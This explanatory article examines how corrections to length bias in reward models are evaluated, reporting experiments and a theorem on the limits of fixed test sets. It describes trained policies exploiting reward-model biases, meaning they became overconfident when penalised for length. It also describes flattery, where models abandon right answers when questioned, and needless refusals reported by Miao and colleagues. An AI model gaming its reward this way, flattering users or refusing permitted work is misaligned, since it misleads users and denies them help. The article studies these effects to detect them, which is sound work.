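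An accuracy–length curve compares methods over a range of answer lengths. *ODIN* used an early form of it in 2024. It trained many policies with each method, plotted a quality score against average answer length, and compared the methods' best scores at each length. The score was 50 plus the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, so a policy that won 50% and lost 30% scored 70. Comparing answers of equal length offsets much of the judge's preference for long ones. But the curve requires many training runs, and a method with more runs has more chances to score well by luck. In *ODIN*'s main comparison, the older methods had more settings to search, which makes its advantage over them more convincing.

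A length-controlled win rate needs only one policy. It estimates how often a model's answers would win if they were as long as its rival's. The adjustment removes only part of the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Yuan and colleagues in which one model's adjusted win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

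Bounhar and colleagues propose a single score, efficiency-adjusted accuracy, which combines accuracy $a$ with average length $L$:

$$a \cdot \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest average lengths among the models compared, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\gamma = 3$, the value they use, the model with the shortest responses keeps its full accuracy and the one with the longest keeps 5% of its accuracy, however close their lengths are. On the school problems of GSM-Plus, the averages ranged only from 1,373 to 2,124 tokens, but the penalty reduced the accuracy of the model with the longest average from 89.2% to a score of 4.4.

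A model's score also depends on which other models are in the table. The first score column below gives the published results for AIME 2025. The other two columns show the scores that the same formula gives for fewer models.

| Model | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Score among all six | Score without the harder-stage model | Score among the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 73.3% | 21,090 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
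| After easier stage | 60.0% | 10,604 | 43.7 | 60.0 | – |
| After harder stage | 70.0% | 9,368 | 70.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 86.7% | 17,888 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 40.0% | 13,812 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 26.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 30.0% | 13,136 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 30.0 |

Removing one model from the comparison raises the easier-stage model's score from 43.7 to 60.0, although its responses are the same. The ranking can change too. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores higher than SmolLM3-3B when all six models are compared, but lower when only the last three are. Fixing $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ in advance would solve this, but reporting accuracy and length separately is simpler and preserves more information.

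### Shorter, but more often wrong

Lamparth and colleagues looked for side effects that these measures would miss. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, with GRPO on general requests. The reward was a reward model's score $R$ minus a charge for length:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

The twelve training runs used a length penalty $\lambda$ of 0, 4 or 8, with four random seeds at each value, and each run lasted 600 steps. At $\lambda = 8$, every 100 tokens reduced the reward by 8 points. The runs with $\lambda = 0$ show the effect of the same training without a penalty.

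Each model then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, it also stated the probability that its answer was right. To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped answers with similar stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In a separate test of flattery, they counted how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one when the user questioned it.

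| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
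| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Compared with unpenalised training, the strongest penalty made responses 17% shorter and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called this a success. The model also became more overconfident. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of them.

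The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions, the interval would be much narrower if the four runs had similar accuracy, so some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others. The changes at $\lambda = 4$ are mostly in the same direction but are at or near the limit of statistical significance.

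Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected training towards another feature that reward models score highly. Earlier studies found that reward models give confident answers higher scores than hedged ones. Hedging also uses tokens, so a policy that stops hedging can earn a higher score and a smaller penalty. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model's higher scores for confidence caused the change, and the penalty may have harmed written answers in some other way. The evidence that the penalty caused the loss is much stronger, because the unpenalised runs kept their accuracy and all twelve runs used the same starting model, reward model and prompts.

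Other models may develop different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues, who trained three models with PPO, a similar length penalty and a different reward model. The win rate still fell late in training, which Miao and colleagues blamed on needless refusals. They gave examples of such refusals but did not measure them against a policy trained without the penalty.

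### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a correction that removes one bias from a reward and leads the policy to change in another unwanted way. To classify a correction, they compare the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one. The outcome depends on whether the responses' true value changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed:

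| Change in true value | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The runs with $\lambda = 8$ count as harmful substitution if we treat TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true value and stated confidence as an unwanted feature. The outcome of a method can also depend on which responses a developer uses to estimate the bias, such as ones labelled by people or by a language model.

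The table counts a change in either direction, so a correction that made a model briefer, more accurate and less flattering would be a contaminated success, even though most developers would welcome all three changes. A developer should also check whether the other feature got better or worse.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. They may check that its scores no longer depend on length and that it still ranks better responses higher. But a policy trained on the corrected reward starts writing different responses, and the reward model's other biases may matter more on those.

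Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true value of every response in the set. They construct four cases that look identical on the test set but have different outcomes.

In the proof, three numbers describe each response, and we can think of them as length, confidence and correctness. The reward model adds all three, but only correctness has true value. The correction removes length from the sum. The three numbers are unrelated in the test set. The test set, rewards and correction are the same in every case, and the starting policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and correctness in their responses.

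Under the KL objective, removing length from the reward changes the average of another feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
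| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correction helps if the starting policy's longer responses tend to be less correct, because rewarding length was then lowering correctness, but it does harm if they tend to be more correct. You can't tell from the test set which is true, because length and correctness are unrelated there.

In the substitution case, confidence falls, so the policy doesn't actually replace one bias with more of another. This makes "substitution" a poor label, but it doesn't weaken the proof, because if length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5 instead, confidence would rise and the test set would look the same.

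### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that each prompt gets one response and that training reaches the best possible policy for a fixed, positive $\beta$. The rewards and features must also be bounded over the responses that the starting policy can write. In the test set, no feature may duplicate a combination of the others, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. This last condition often fails in real text, since a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks, but the proof requires only one artificial setting where it holds.

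The proof also requires test responses that differ from the starting policy's. If the responses come from that policy and the tester knows $\beta$, the tester can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each response in proportion to $\exp(R/\beta)$. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

The theorem shows that tests on fixed responses can fail, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 when each reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 after PPO. A fixed test can therefore help screen out poor reward models, but a good result doesn't show that a correction worked.

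A near-zero overall correlation between reward and length does not show whether a correction improved a reward model's choices. Lamparth and colleagues also retested a correction by Huang and colleagues that had nearly removed this correlation. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 responses to a prompt, with and without the correction. On AlpacaEval, the corrected picks won significantly more often for two reward models, significantly less often for two, and about equally often for the fifth. These effects were small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. On the GSM8K maths problems, however, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's picks, those of AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

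Tests that only compare rankings also miss changes in the reward's scale. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but the best policy depends on $R/\beta$, so training behaves as if the KL penalty were twice as strong. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can seem to help only because it makes the effective KL penalty stronger or weaker.

### What would be enough

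A matching theorem shows that a tester can identify a correction's outcome by comparing responses from the policies trained on the original and corrected rewards. The tester must also know the true value of those responses and which features are unwanted. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which classify a correction by how it changes the responses' average true value and average level of unwanted features. The theorem is useful mainly because developers can use it to decide what to measure.

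Measurements contain sampling error, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds the margin of error. Under this rule, a small study can miss a real change. In their experiment, the 95% interval for the share of right answers abandoned at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 54% to 66%, so the experiment could have missed a change in flattery of several percentage points.

They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, many of them about length, and found that none reported enough to establish a success:

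| Number of works | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | True value fell in at least one setting |
| 12 | True value apparently rose, but the work did not measure side effects across a stated list of unwanted features |
| 13 | The work did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on true value |

A correction without this evidence may still have worked. The review judged most of these works by a standard that did not exist when they were written. Two of the five failures come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests, and one of those concerns a method that some of them had proposed. Another failure is open to dispute. When Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% in one setting. They called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

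The review's clearest finding is that researchers measure little beyond their main results. Of the 12 works that came closest, only three tracked any other behaviour. All three tracked length, and one also tracked refusals. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy.

### A testing procedure

Lamparth and colleagues' advice, with a few additions for length, leads to this procedure:

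1. Before training, decide how to measure a good answer and list the unwanted features that might change. Include at least length, confidence and flattery, and add refusals, formatting or missing information where they matter.
2. Train policies with and without the correction from the same starting model, using the same prompts, number of steps and several random seeds.
3. Give both sets of policies new prompts, including open questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Judge quality with something independent of the training reward, such as checked facts or human ratings.
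4. Compare every listed feature, with margins of error. For length, report reasoning and answers separately, and easy and hard problems separately.
5. Report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, and repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.
6. If quality fell, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them beats no correction at all, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

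Flattery is on the list because it can be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore favour agreement over a longer explanation of what the person did wrong. The link between endorsement and length is only a correlation, and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts had no reliable link with length.

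### What the procedure costs and misses

Training with four seeds with the correction and four without takes eight runs, and repeating this with a second starting model brings the total to sixteen. Sixteen runs are feasible for a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 600 steps, which fits on one GPU. Bounhar and colleagues report that training their 4-billion-parameter reasoning model took 250 GPU-days, so sixteen such runs would take 4,000. Few developers could train the largest models sixteen times for every change to the reward.

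A developer can test a correction with less compute by sampling many responses from the starting policy, without training it, and comparing the ones that the original and corrected reward models score highest. This can reveal some side effects early, but it can't show behaviour that the starting policy rarely or never produces, so the developer would still need at least one short training run before relying on the correction.

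Checking more features catches more side effects but also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if nothing changed. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each change or by repeating the runs that showed one.

Even if the test finds no problems, it covers only the features on the list. Averages can also hide a change, for example if a model becomes overconfident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones. If the judge of quality shares the reward model's biases, the test may count a worse answer as an improvement. Dense prose could pass every check on this list unless the developer has people read the answers and tests whether they understood them.
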